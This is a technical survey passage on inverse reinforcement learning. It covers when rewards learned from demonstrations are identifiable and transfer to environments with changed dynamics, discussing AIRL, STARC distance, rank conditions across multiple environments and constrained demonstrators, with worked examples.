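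Any other distance with both upper and lower bounds on regret agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The earlier EPIC distance, from Gleave and co-authors, has a regret bound but does not depend on the dynamics, which limits its use for studying changes in dynamics.

### Why no change of dynamics is small enough

Skalse and Abate prove that, for every true reward, there is another that fits the demonstrations equally well but has different optimal policies in the target environment. Their theorem builds on *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). The theorem assumes that the source and target dynamics differ for at least one action in one state, and that the reward may be any function of the state, the action and the next state. It also assumes that successor redistribution in the source environment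 leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. This is true of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators, and of any other whose behaviour depends on the reward only through action-values.

The proof treats the rewards for the possible next states of one action as unknowns. Fitting the demonstrations fixes their average under the source probabilities, which gives one linear equation. Requiring any chosen average under the target probabilities gives a second. Both lists of probabilities sum to 1, so if they differ, neither is a multiple of the other and the two equations always have a solution.

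Suppose button 1 leads to A with probability 0.8 in the source environment and 0.79 in the target, and otherwise leads to B, while button 2 always leads to B. Take the true reward and add x for pressing button 1 and arriving in A, and y for pressing it and arriving in B. The additions should average 0 in the source environment and −1 in the target:

0.8x + 0.2y = 0

0.79x + 0.21y = −1

The solution is x = 20 and y = −80. No demonstration in the source environment can distinguish this reward from the true one. In the target environment, pressing button 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.711 under the true reward but −0.289 under the learned one. A change of one percentage point therefore makes the agent press button 2 and lose the whole 0.711.

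The change can even be off the demonstrator's usual route. In the example with reliable buttons, the target environment might differ only in that pressing button 1 in B leaves the agent in B 1% of the time. Nobody ever stayed in B in the source environment, so a reward of 1,000 for staying there fits the demonstrations. That reward makes B worth about 10 in the target environment, so the agent gives up A to go there.

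A second theorem shows how far apart two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be in the target environment. Let N be a reward that averages zero for every action in the source environment but matters in the target, such as the 20 and −80 above. If R fits the demonstrations, so does R + αN for any number α, positive or negative. When α is very large in either direction, αN outweighs R, so the standardised reward is almost the same as that of N if α is positive and almost its exact opposite if α is negative. The set of fitting rewards therefore contains pairs whose STARC distance in the target environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for every true reward and for any difference between the two dynamics, however small.

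The theorem concerns the distance between two fitting rewards, so the learned reward could still be close to the true one. But if two fitting rewards are at distance 1 from each other, any reward the learner outputs is at least 0.5 away from one of them, and that one might be the true reward.

### The slippery grid

In the button examples with reliable wiring, the problem comes from transitions that never happened in the source environment. But more varied experience does not always help. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the observer sees every relevant transition repeatedly and still can't tell which way the agent wants to go.

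The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the grid wraps around, so an agent that leaves by one edge returns by the opposite one. In the source environment the floor is slippery. Choosing right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. In the target environment the floor is dry, and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. The reward depends only on the direction in which the agent actually travels. With the following reward values, equal behaviour in the source environment does not carry over to the target environment.

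| Direction travelled | Plain reward | Diagonal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or straight down | 0 | 0 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery floor, choosing to move right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the plain reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the diagonal reward. Under both rewards, choosing left earns −1, and choosing up or down earns 0 because the slips to either side cancel. All three kinds of demonstrator therefore behave identically under the two rewards. The observer knows exactly where the agent landed, but the agent did not choose where it landed, so the landings are no evidence of which reward it has.

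On the dry floor the diagonal moves disappear. Moving right earns 1 under the plain reward and −1 under the diagonal one, and the signs are reversed for moving left. If the plain reward is the true one and the discount factor is 0.9, the best policy moves right forever and earns 10. An agent that learned the diagonal reward moves left forever and earns −10, the worst possible return. The target environment is also the easier one to act in, since the agent fully controls where it goes.

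### Where the harm comes from

Potential shaping accounts for much of the ambiguity in the source environment, but it does not make transfer fail as long as it applies to full transitions. The shaped version of the true reward gives 0.9 for arriving in A by either button, so it still works with the wires crossed. The agent presses button 2 and earns the full 0.9, because the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

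The damage happens when someone averages that reward over next states to get a reward on state-action pairs. With the original wiring, button 1 always led to A, so "0.9 for arriving in A" becomes "0.9 for pressing button 1". The shaped reward now contains the old dynamics:

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE_old[ Φ(s′) ] − Φ(s)

In the target environment, harmless shaping would need the average of Φ under the new dynamics. What is left over is an error of

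γ( E_old[ Φ(s′) ] − E_new[ Φ(s′) ] )

for each action. With the wires crossed, this error is +0.9 for button 1 in Start and −0.9 for button 2. The true advantage of button 2 is 0.9, and the two errors together turn it into −0.9.

Averaging the reward over next states under the old dynamics is itself a successor redistribution, since it leaves the expected reward of every action unchanged in the source environment. It is therefore the same kind of mistake as assigning arbitrary rewards to particular next states, but it is much easier to make. Nobody would choose 20 and −80 by hand, whereas a reward on state-action pairs is a standard choice that looks like a simplification.

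### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that some of the rewards that fit are bad, but not that a learner is likely to choose one, and it puts no limit on how contrived they are. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.79, reversing the agent's choice by successor redistribution alone requires a gap of more than 71 between the two added rewards, when the true reward never exceeds 1. A smaller change in the dynamics would require a larger gap. The STARC distance ignores the size of this gap because it divides out the size of the reward. An observer who knows roughly how large the rewards are could rule out such cases, so approximate transfer between similar dynamics may still be possible.

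The slippery grid example requires a large change in the dynamics, though not extreme numbers. If the floor is only partly dry, the diagonal reward still makes moving right the best action. The average reward for that action stays positive until the probability of going straight exceeds 2/3. In the source environment, that probability is 1/3.

The theorem also assumes that all demonstrations come from one environment. Villin and colleagues point out that transfer is possible when the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different dynamics.

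In an appendix, Skalse and Abate examine whether extra assumptions about rewards would let a reward learned in one environment carry over to another. Assumptions about the true reward alone are not enough, because however reasonable that reward is, another reward fits the behaviour equally well but works badly in the target environment. A rule for choosing among the rewards that fit is not enough by itself either. If two possible true rewards produce the same behaviour, the learner outputs the same reward for both, which can't be right for both if they call for different behaviour in the target environment.

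Combining the two can work, because if the true reward belongs to a restricted set and the learner outputs only members of that set, the counterparts may all lie outside it. In the extreme case, the set contains a single reward, so no ambiguity remains. Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version. If the true reward is very likely to have some property, such as being simple or being zero almost everywhere, and the learner looks for rewards with that property, then a guarantee for the restricted set holds with the same high probability.

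The paper's main example of a restriction that blocks the theorem is to allow only rewards on state-action pairs. No two different rewards of this kind are successor redistributions of each other, so the proof no longer works. The paper cautions that avoiding the theorem does not provide a guarantee, and the two-button environment shows this. The true reward and the reward for the button press both depend only on the state and action, yet they are still at distance 1 when the wires cross. A technical remark in the appendix explains why. Within this restricted set, redistribution alone changes nothing and shaping alone can only add a constant, but combining them still allows any potential, averaged over the old dynamics.

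Choosing the reward with the fewest nonzero entries does not recover the true reward here either. The true reward is nonzero for two state-action pairs, one for each button in A, while the reward for the button press is nonzero for only one.

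## Rewards that depend only on the state

The reward for the button press fits the demonstrations because a reward on state-action pairs can pay for the press itself. A reward that depends only on the current state can't do this. In the two-button environment, a soft-optimal demonstrator with T = 1 presses button 1 in Start with log-odds of 0.9. A state-only reward produces these log-odds only if A is worth exactly 1 more than B:

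0.9 × (R(A) − R(B)) = 0.9

With the wires crossed, an agent that plans with any reward satisfying this equation presses button 2 and reaches A.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, an algorithm built on this idea. AIRL learns a reward on states and a separate shaping term, and keeps only the reward for use in other environments.

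### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues define what such a reward should achieve. Write π*(R, P) for the soft-optimal policy under reward R and dynamics P. A learned reward R′ is disentangled with respect to the true reward R and a set of dynamics if

π*(R′, P) = π*(R, P) for every P in the set

The definition is all or nothing and does not measure how much an agent loses when the policies differ. It also depends on the set of dynamics, so a reward that is disentangled with respect to the two wirings of the buttons can still fail under a third.

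Their first theorem gives conditions under which a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The true reward and the learned reward must both depend only on the state, the learned reward must reproduce the demonstrator's policy in the source environment, and the source dynamics must be decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked to each other.

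The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by potential shaping, averaged over next states:

R′(s) = R(s) + γE[ Φ(s′) ] − Φ(s) for every action a

Neither reward depends on the action, so the average potential of the next state must be the same for every action taken in a state s. If the dynamics are deterministic, all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. The links between states extend this equality to the whole environment, so the potential is constant and R′ equals R plus a constant.

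This step requires deterministic dynamics, although the theorem's statement doesn't mention them. With random transitions, two actions can have the same average potential even though the individual next states have different potentials. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, so all states are linked. Because the choice of action has no effect, the demonstrator chooses actions at random both when the reward is the same everywhere and when it is 10 higher in one state. Both rewards depend only on the state, and no demonstration can distinguish them.

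Conversely, under the second theorem, a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only. The argument is short for rewards on state-action pairs. Under dynamics where actions have no effect, an agent with a state-only true reward chooses at random, so a disentangled reward can't favour any action. But Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state, where it is too strong because potential shaping on full transitions preserves behaviour under any dynamics.

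### How the algorithm works

AIRL trains a policy and a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) )

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the current policy, and g and h are functions that the algorithm learns. The function g is meant to become the reward, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. Training repeats four steps:

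1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust g and h so that D separates the demonstrations from the policy's transitions.
3. Give each transition the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s). The average of −log π(a | s) over actions sampled from the policy is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as a soft-optimal agent would.

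If training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator's best output is 1/2 everywhere, which makes f = log π(a | s). That function is useless as a reward under different dynamics, so transfer depends on splitting f correctly into g, the true reward, and h, the soft value of each state.

Fu and colleagues prove that the split is right, up to constants, if the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, the true reward depends only on the state, and training reaches this ideal end point. The two ways of writing f must agree:

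g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = R(s) + γV_soft(s′) − V_soft(s)

If we put the terms in s on one side and those in s′ on the other, we see that V_soft − h has the same value in all states that can follow s. Because of the links, V_soft − h is then constant everywhere, so g − R is constant too.

Random transitions also cause a problem, because f then generally has no exact solution. Suppose button 1 leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B otherwise, while button 2 always leads to B. The demonstrator presses button 1 with probability 0.67. For the step from Start to B, f has to equal log 0.67 = −0.40 if the agent pressed button 1 and log 0.33 = −1.12 if it pressed button 2. But f cannot take both values, because it does not depend on the button when g depends only on the state. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the split as approximate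 under stochastic dynamics.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* by estimating the dynamics and including the estimate in the shaping. They report that their method outperforms existing ones on locomotion tasks with random transitions and is competitive on deterministic ones. Averaging h over the possible next states would remove the conflict in the example, since the two buttons have different averages.

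### A shortcut to End

The two-button environment has deterministic dynamics and a state-only true reward, but a state-only learned reward can still fail there. A reward of −4 in A, −5 in B and 0 in Start and End fits the demonstrations because A is worth 1 more than B. This reward also works with the wires crossed.

Suppose that in the target environment, button 1 still leads to A but button 2 leads straight to End. Under the true reward, button 1 is worth 0.9 and button 2 is worth 0. Under the learned reward, button 1 is worth 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 and button 2 is still worth 0. The agent therefore presses button 2 and gets a true return of 0 instead of 0.9.

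Decomposability is the premise that fails. Start leads to both A and B, so those two states are linked. But A, B and End each lead only to End, and nothing leads to Start, so End and Start have no links to other states. The demonstrations show how A compares with B, but not how either compares with End. The discriminator can't distinguish the wrong reward from the true one, because switching to the wrong reward leaves f unchanged if h also falls by 5 in A and B and by 4.5 in Start.

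Cao and colleagues describe the failure in terms of when the agent moves between groups of states. Dynamics are not decomposable if the agent enters one group whenever it leaves another, and never enters it from anywhere else. Here the agent enters A or B exactly when it leaves Start. Adding 4.5 to the reward in Start and subtracting 5 from the rewards in A and B therefore leaves every return from Start unchanged, since 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The same problem would arise in any task whose stages always come in the same order, such as an assembly job where the worker never skips or repeats a stage.

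More varied transitions would remove this ambiguity. If Start had a third button leading to End, and End had a button leading back to Start, all four states would be linked and the demonstrations would determine the state-only reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues suggest using an environment where the agent can stay in any state and can get from any state to any other.

Cao and colleagues also give an exact condition that covers random transitions. A state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if every non-constant potential has an average over next states that depends on the action in at least one state. This condition reduces to decomposability if the dynamics are deterministic, or if the number of independent actions in every state equals the number of possible next states. Actions are independent if no action's next-state probabilities are a weighted combination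 of the others'. The condition correctly excludes the example where actions have no effect, because no potential's average depends on the action there.

### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on small, randomly generated environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and planning with this reward still gave an optimal policy after they replaced the dynamics with new, randomly generated ones. A version with g on state-action pairs learned a shaped reward instead, and planning with it under the new dynamics did only slightly better than acting at random. The theorem about the split does not cover the state-only result because the transitions were stochastic.

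Two larger tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing, so the old route led into the wall. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and its two front legs were shrunk and disabled for testing. The researchers learned a reward in the training environment, trained a new policy on it in the test environment, and averaged the scores over five runs.

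The experiments compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories, and with a policy learned in the training environment by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which doesn't produce a reusable reward. In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. GAN-GCL scored about −40 and the GAIL policy −29.9.

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
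|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Copied GAIL policy | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while the other methods did not move it forwards. This 2017 result showed that a learned reward could produce a gait that nobody had demonstrated. But the score of 130.3 is far below 315.5, so either the reward did not meet the definition of disentangled, or the new policy did not optimise it well.

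The paper's appendix mentions a practical problem that the theorems don't cover. By the end of training, the reward only has to guide a policy that is already nearly right, so it may work poorly when used to train a new policy from scratch. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

### Later tests and repairs

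*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused the maze and ant tasks with a variant of AIRL that also learns from older data, and again found that the learned reward helped after a change in dynamics. However, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several studies in which AIRL transferred poorly. They argue that the reinforcement learning algorithm used for training caused this, not AIRL itself.

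Their theoretical argument is wrong. It replaces decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy: the rank of P − I must be one less than the number of states. They show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition. But the two-button environment also meets it, with a rank of 3 for four states, yet the reward of −4 in A and −5 in B fits the demonstrations there. The error is in the proof, which assumes that the difference between the two rewards is already zero when solving for the potential.

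Zhang and colleagues ran five transfer tests: the original maze and ant, two harder mazes, and an ant with legs twice as long. They learned the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, then trained the new policy with one that reuses old data. In all five tests, this came close to training on the true reward. Learning the reward with an algorithm that reuses old data gave poor results. A transfer may therefore fail because of poor optimisation, even where the reward is identifiable in principle.

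Gui and Doshi (2025), by contrast, point out in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* that a state-only reward can still depend on the source dynamics, because the dynamics affect which states the demonstrator visits. For example, ants with different legs disabled hold their legs in different positions, though their torsos move in much the same way.

Their method, TraIRL, learns from demonstrations in two source environments. One neural network compresses the states from both into a shared description, and a separate network for each environment reconstructs the original states from it. The discriminator compares the demonstrator with the learner using only the shared description, which encourages a reward based on what the environments have in common. Gui and Doshi then use this reward to train a new policy in a third environment, without any demonstrations from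 that environment.

| Target task | AIRL | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, no disabled legs | 2,684 | 4,746 | 7,590 |
| Ant, a new pair of legs disabled | 947 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
| Robot arm, from feeding a person to scratching an itch | −22.4 | −3.8 | −1.2 |

AIRL does badly here, but it also reached only 29% to 58% of the expert's score on the cheetah and ant tasks in the source environments, so its low scores in the target are not a clean test of transfer. On the healthy cheetah, TraIRL's reward concentrated on the torso and did not encourage coordinated leg movements, which Gui and Doshi say is why it fell short of the expert. Their transfer theorem also assumes that the new policy, once trained in the target, behaves like the source experts in the shared description, which nobody can check before trying the transfer.

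In a follow-up, *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) tested larger changes by combining dynamics and goals that the learner had seen separately but never together. On four simulated bodies, TraIRL reached 96% to 98% of the expert's return when only the dynamics changed, but 50% to 57% on the new combinations. The new method, which learns separate descriptions of the dynamics and the goal, reached 93% to 97% on those combinations. It requires labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task. The learned reward takes these labels as inputs, so it no longer depends only on the state.

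It also needs data from the target. The standard test supplied a fifth of the states from one expert trajectory there. On Half Cheetah, the return was 95% of the expert's with that share, 27% with a twentieth of the states, and 4% with no target data. All the methods compared, including TraIRL, scored 6% or less without target data.

### When actions carry a cost

The state-only approach assumes that the demonstrator doesn't care which actions it takes. This is often false for people and robots, since actions take effort, fuel or money. In ordinary imitation without transfer, Fu and colleagues found that restricting AIRL to state-only rewards made little difference on a swimming task (136.4 against 139.1) but roughly halved the score on Half Cheetah (891.9 against 1,839.8). A state-only reward cannot penalize effort, though they do not say whether this caused the drop.

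In the two-button environment, suppose button 2 is stiff in Start, so pressing it gives a reward of −1.5. The log-odds of pressing button 1 rise to 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4. A state-only learner fits these log-odds by giving A a reward 2.4/0.9 = 2.67 higher than B's. If the wires are then crossed, the agent can reach A only by pressing button 2. Its true return for doing so is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, while pressing button 1 returns 0, so it should press button 1. An agent that optimizes the learned reward presses button 2 and gets −0.6.

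An observer can sometimes detect the mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward fits a policy if and only if there are state values v for which

T log( π(a | s)/π(b | s) ) = γ( E[ v(s′) | s, a ] − E[ v(s′) | s, b ] )

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. If button 2 is stiff everywhere, the demonstrator also prefers button 1 in A. Both buttons lead from A to End, so the right side is 0 but the left side is 1.5, and no state-only reward fits. If the button is stiff only in Start, the equation has a solution and the observer gets no warning. When it has no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the values that come closest, which give a reward that depends on actions as little as possible.

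Kim and colleagues allow rewards on state-action pairs, including penalties for effort, but require the demonstrator to have a deadline. The dynamics must be deterministic, the observer must know how many steps the task lasts, and the reward function must not change between steps. The deadline helps separate liking an action from liking its consequences. Suppose the agent could return to Start. With one step left, a demonstrator who cares only about being in A has no reason to prefer button 1, because it will never collect the reward there, while one who likes pressing button 1 still prefers it.

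With deterministic dynamics and T = 1, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The demonstrations therefore determine the difference in total reward between any two trajectories from the same starting state. Each difference gives a linear equation in the rewards of the state-action pairs, where the coefficient of each pair is the difference in how often the two trajectories visit it. Whether the rewards can be identified depends on how many of these equations are independent.

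Kim and colleagues use a graph to determine when the reward can be identified. The graph has a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every point can be reached from every other, a long enough task identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single state where the agent can stay put makes such a graph aperiodic. They recommend that scientists who study what a mouse wants by watching it in a maze give the mouse the option of staying still.

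The original two-button environment does not meet the condition, because the agent never returns to Start. Whenever the agent presses button 1, it also passes through A, so we can't use a deadline to distinguish a reward for the press from a reward for being in A.

| Result | Rewards covered | Task and dynamics | Condition for identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | State only | Endless, deterministic | All states linked |
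| Cao and colleagues, action-independent rewards | State only | Endless, any dynamics | Only constant potentials average the same for every action |
| Kim and colleagues | State-action pairs, fixed over time | Known number of steps, deterministic | Aperiodic graph, if every pair can be reached from every other |
| Cao and colleagues, finite tasks | State-action pairs, fixed over time | Known number of steps and final reward, any dynamics | All states reachable at a common time, and enough independent patterns of visits |

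All four results assume a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known temperature and identify the reward up to a constant. The last two no longer apply if the reward can change from step to step, because shaping becomes possible again.

Economists have another way to deal with rewards that depend on actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, presents a result of Magnac and Thesmar from 2002 that relies on an anchor action, one whose reward the observer already knows in every state. Buying nothing, with a reward of 0, is a natural choice in a study of shoppers. If a₀ is the anchor action, the soft values must satisfy

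V_soft(s) = R(s, a₀) − T log π(a₀ | s) + γE[ V_soft(s′) | s, a₀ ]

V_soft is the only unknown in this equation, which has only one solution because γ is below 1. The policy then determines the rewards of all the other actions.

If the assumed anchor is wrong, the recovered reward can be wrong too. If an observer of the two-button environment assumes that button 1 earns 0 in every state, the equation gives a reward of −0.9 for pressing button 2 in Start and 0 for everything else. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but when the wires are crossed it makes the agent press button 1 and end up in B. The assumption was wrong only in A, where pressing button 1 earns 1.

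## Identifying the reward from several environments

An anchor action and a restriction to state-only rewards are both assumptions about the reward. Watching the same demonstrator in a second environment can replace such an assumption with evidence. The same reward has to explain both sets of demonstrations, and a reward that fits the first set by accident usually predicts the wrong behaviour once the dynamics or the discount factor change.

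In the two-button environment, let d be the extra reward for pressing button 1 instead of button 2 in Start, and let D be the amount by which A is worth more than B. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with T = 1, the log-odds of pressing button 1 are d + 0.9D with the original wires and d − 0.9D with the wires crossed. If the demonstrator only cares about being in A, the observer therefore has two equations:

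d + 0.9D = 0.9

d − 0.9D = −0.9

The only solution to these equations is d = 0 and D = 1. The reward for the button press, with d = 0.9 and D = 0, satisfies the first equation but not the second.

Changing the discount factor can also distinguish the two rewards. With the original wires and a discount factor of 0.5, a demonstrator who cares about A presses button 1 with log-odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time. One who likes the button press itself still presses it 71% of the time, because that reward is immediate and so isn't discounted.

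### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Each soft-optimal policy fixes the reward except for one free number per state, and both policies come from the same reward, so

R(s, a) = T log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[ v₁(s′) ]

R(s, a) = T log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[ v₂(s′) ]

The subscripts refer to the two environments. Subtracting one line from the other removes the reward and leaves one linear equation in v₁ and v₂ for each state-action pair. Any two solutions of these equations differ by a pair of functions u₁ and u₂ with

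u₁(s) − γ₁E₁[ u₁(s′) ] = u₂(s) − γ₂E₂[ u₂(s′) ] for every s and a

Each side of the equation is a potential shaping term, averaged over next states, so the equation describes the reward changes that are shaping in both environments. Constant functions always solve it, and they only add a constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of u₁ and u₂ is constant. They prove that the two policies then identify the reward up to a constant, provided some reward fits both.

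They tested this on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, giving the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, the algorithm learned a reward that reproduced the behaviour closely but was wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

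### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues did not check whether their test environments were value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a calculation. For each action a, place the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. Then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown value. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

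rank = 2n − 1

The rank is the number of independent equations. It can't reach 2n, because the constant solution always exists. If the rank is 2n − 1, the reward is determined up to a constant. If it is lower, some other solution changes the reward by more than a constant.

The two-button environment has four states, so the original and crossed wirings would need a rank of 7. There are eight equations, but the buttons do the same thing in A, B and End, which leaves five different ones:

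- Start, button 1: u₁(Start) − 0.9u₁(A) = u₂(Start) − 0.9u₂(B)
- Start, button 2: u₁(Start) − 0.9u₁(B) = u₂(Start) − 0.9u₂(A)
- A: u₁(A) − 0.9u₁(End) = u₂(A) − 0.9u₂(End)
- B: u₁(B) − 0.9u₁(End) = u₂(B) − 0.9u₂(End)
- End: 0.1u₁(End) = 0.1u₂(End)

The last three make u₁ and u₂ equal in End, A and B. The first two then force the value in A to equal the value in B. Three numbers remain free, so the rank is 5 and the reward is not identified. The observer can add any number x to the reward in Start, any y to the rewards in both A and B, and any z to the reward in End.

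### What a particular target needs

For many targets, this freedom does no harm. As long as both buttons in Start lead to A or B, with any probabilities, every policy collects the additions x, then y, then z forever. The additions therefore cancel when policies are compared, and the agent still heads for A.

They stop cancelling once button 2 leads straight to End. If y = −5 and the other two are zero, the learned reward is −4 in A and −5 in B. This is the same reward that failed with this shortcut before, so watching a second wiring has not ruled it out.

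Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether demonstrations from two environments are enough for a given third one, the target. They are enough if demonstrations from the target would rule out no further rewards. The test adds n columns to the matrix for the values in the target, and rows that compare the target with the first environment. Every reward that fits the demonstrations gives the right soft-optimal policy in the target if and only if these additions raise the matrix's rank by exactly n. For a target that connects the buttons to A and B in some other way, the rank rises from 5 to 9, which is an increase of n = 4, so the test passes. For the target with the shortcut to End, the rank rises to 10, so the test fails. The test requires the target's dynamics but no demonstrations there.

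Demonstrations from three environments identify the reward up to a constant if the larger matrix has rank 3n − 1, which is 11 here. The pattern continues for more environments. Adding the environment with the shortcut as the third brings the rank to 10. The reward in Start is still undetermined, because no transition leads back to it. If button 1 in End also returned the agent to Start in the third environment, the rank would be 11.

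### Changing only the discount factor

Rolland and colleagues show that if the dynamics stay the same and only the discount factor changes, the rank condition simplifies to the condition under which one demonstrator identifies a state-only reward. A second discount factor can therefore replace the state-only assumption, even when the true reward depends on actions. In the two-button environment, adding a second discount factor gives a rank of 5, the same as crossing the wires.

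Demonstrations at two discount factors are also enough for planning at any third if one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action doesn't change where the agent is likely to end up. The two buttons commute, because any two presses from Start lead to End. Rolland and colleagues give a three-state example where no action has this property and transfer to a third discount factor fails. All of this requires the observer to know the demonstrator's discount factors.

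Full identification was common in the simulations. For 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible. Another simulation used a grid of 100 cells where a move goes to a random neighbouring cell with some probability. Observing the demonstrator at noise levels of 0.4 and 0.2 was enough to identify a reward that included a different penalty for each direction of movement. Observing at one noise level with two discount factors was also enough.

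### Variables that nobody controls

Random environments are a favourable case, because every action affects every part of the state. Many real problems contain an exogenous variable, such as the weather or, for a small investor, a share price. Its next value depends only on its present value, so the agent cannot influence it. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward.

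Suppose we add 100 to every reward on rainy days. The demonstrator can't affect the weather, so given today's weather it expects the same extra reward whatever it does, and its behaviour doesn't change. This is true in every city, however different the climates, so the observer never learns whether the demonstrator likes rain. An agent needs to know this to choose a city to live in, but not to choose clothes for the day.

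Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind, which pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. Each of the 400 states combines a position and a wind direction. The reward stayed unidentified, but demonstrators under four different wind distributions were enough for planning under any other wind distribution, and adding more demonstrators did not help. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

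The other example is an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and productivity is exogenous. With two firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, the rank was 552 instead of the 799 needed. The exogenous variable explains only 20 of the 248 free directions. The others presumably arise because the two firms face similar conditions. Even so, the demonstrations passed the test for a third firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6.

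Assuming that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its output, its remaining capital and its investment removed the ambiguity. With d independent features, the observer adds the feature weights to the unknowns, and the rank has to reach 2n + d − 1, or 2n + d if no combination of features gives a constant reward. For the firm, the rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the demonstrations identified the weights exactly, with no free constant. This result depends on the economist having chosen the right three features.

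### Demonstrators who work within limits

Demonstrators may act under constraints, such as a driver's speed limit or a company's budget. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies soft-optimal demonstrators who must keep some expected discounted cost below a threshold. Its smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. An unconstrained demonstrator with T = 1 would take the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint caps that share at 75%.

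An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.10. An observer who knows about it can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10, because a demonstrator who wanted the restricted action more would stop at the same limit. In general, the observer can add potential shaping and any positive multiple of each binding constraint's cost function to the inferred reward without changing the predicted behavior.

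Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also require a learned reward to work under every small change in the dynamics, not just in one known target, and with any constraint threshold or none. They prove that this is possible if and only if the demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant. Demonstrations from the two wirings of the buttons don't meet this condition. With y = −1,000, a 1% chance that button 2 leads to End instead of B is enough to make the agent prefer button 2.

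In their experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 36 cells, two of which carried a reward, with limits on how much time it could spend in two regions. They tried two classes of reward, one with a separate weight for each of the 20 border cells and one with a weight for every cell. Only the smaller class met their condition for exact identification, which requires that no combination of features looks like shaping or like the cost of a constraint.

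| Learner | Loss with the original limits | Loss with the limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, border cells only | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Knows the limits, all cells | Practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, border cells only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, all cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

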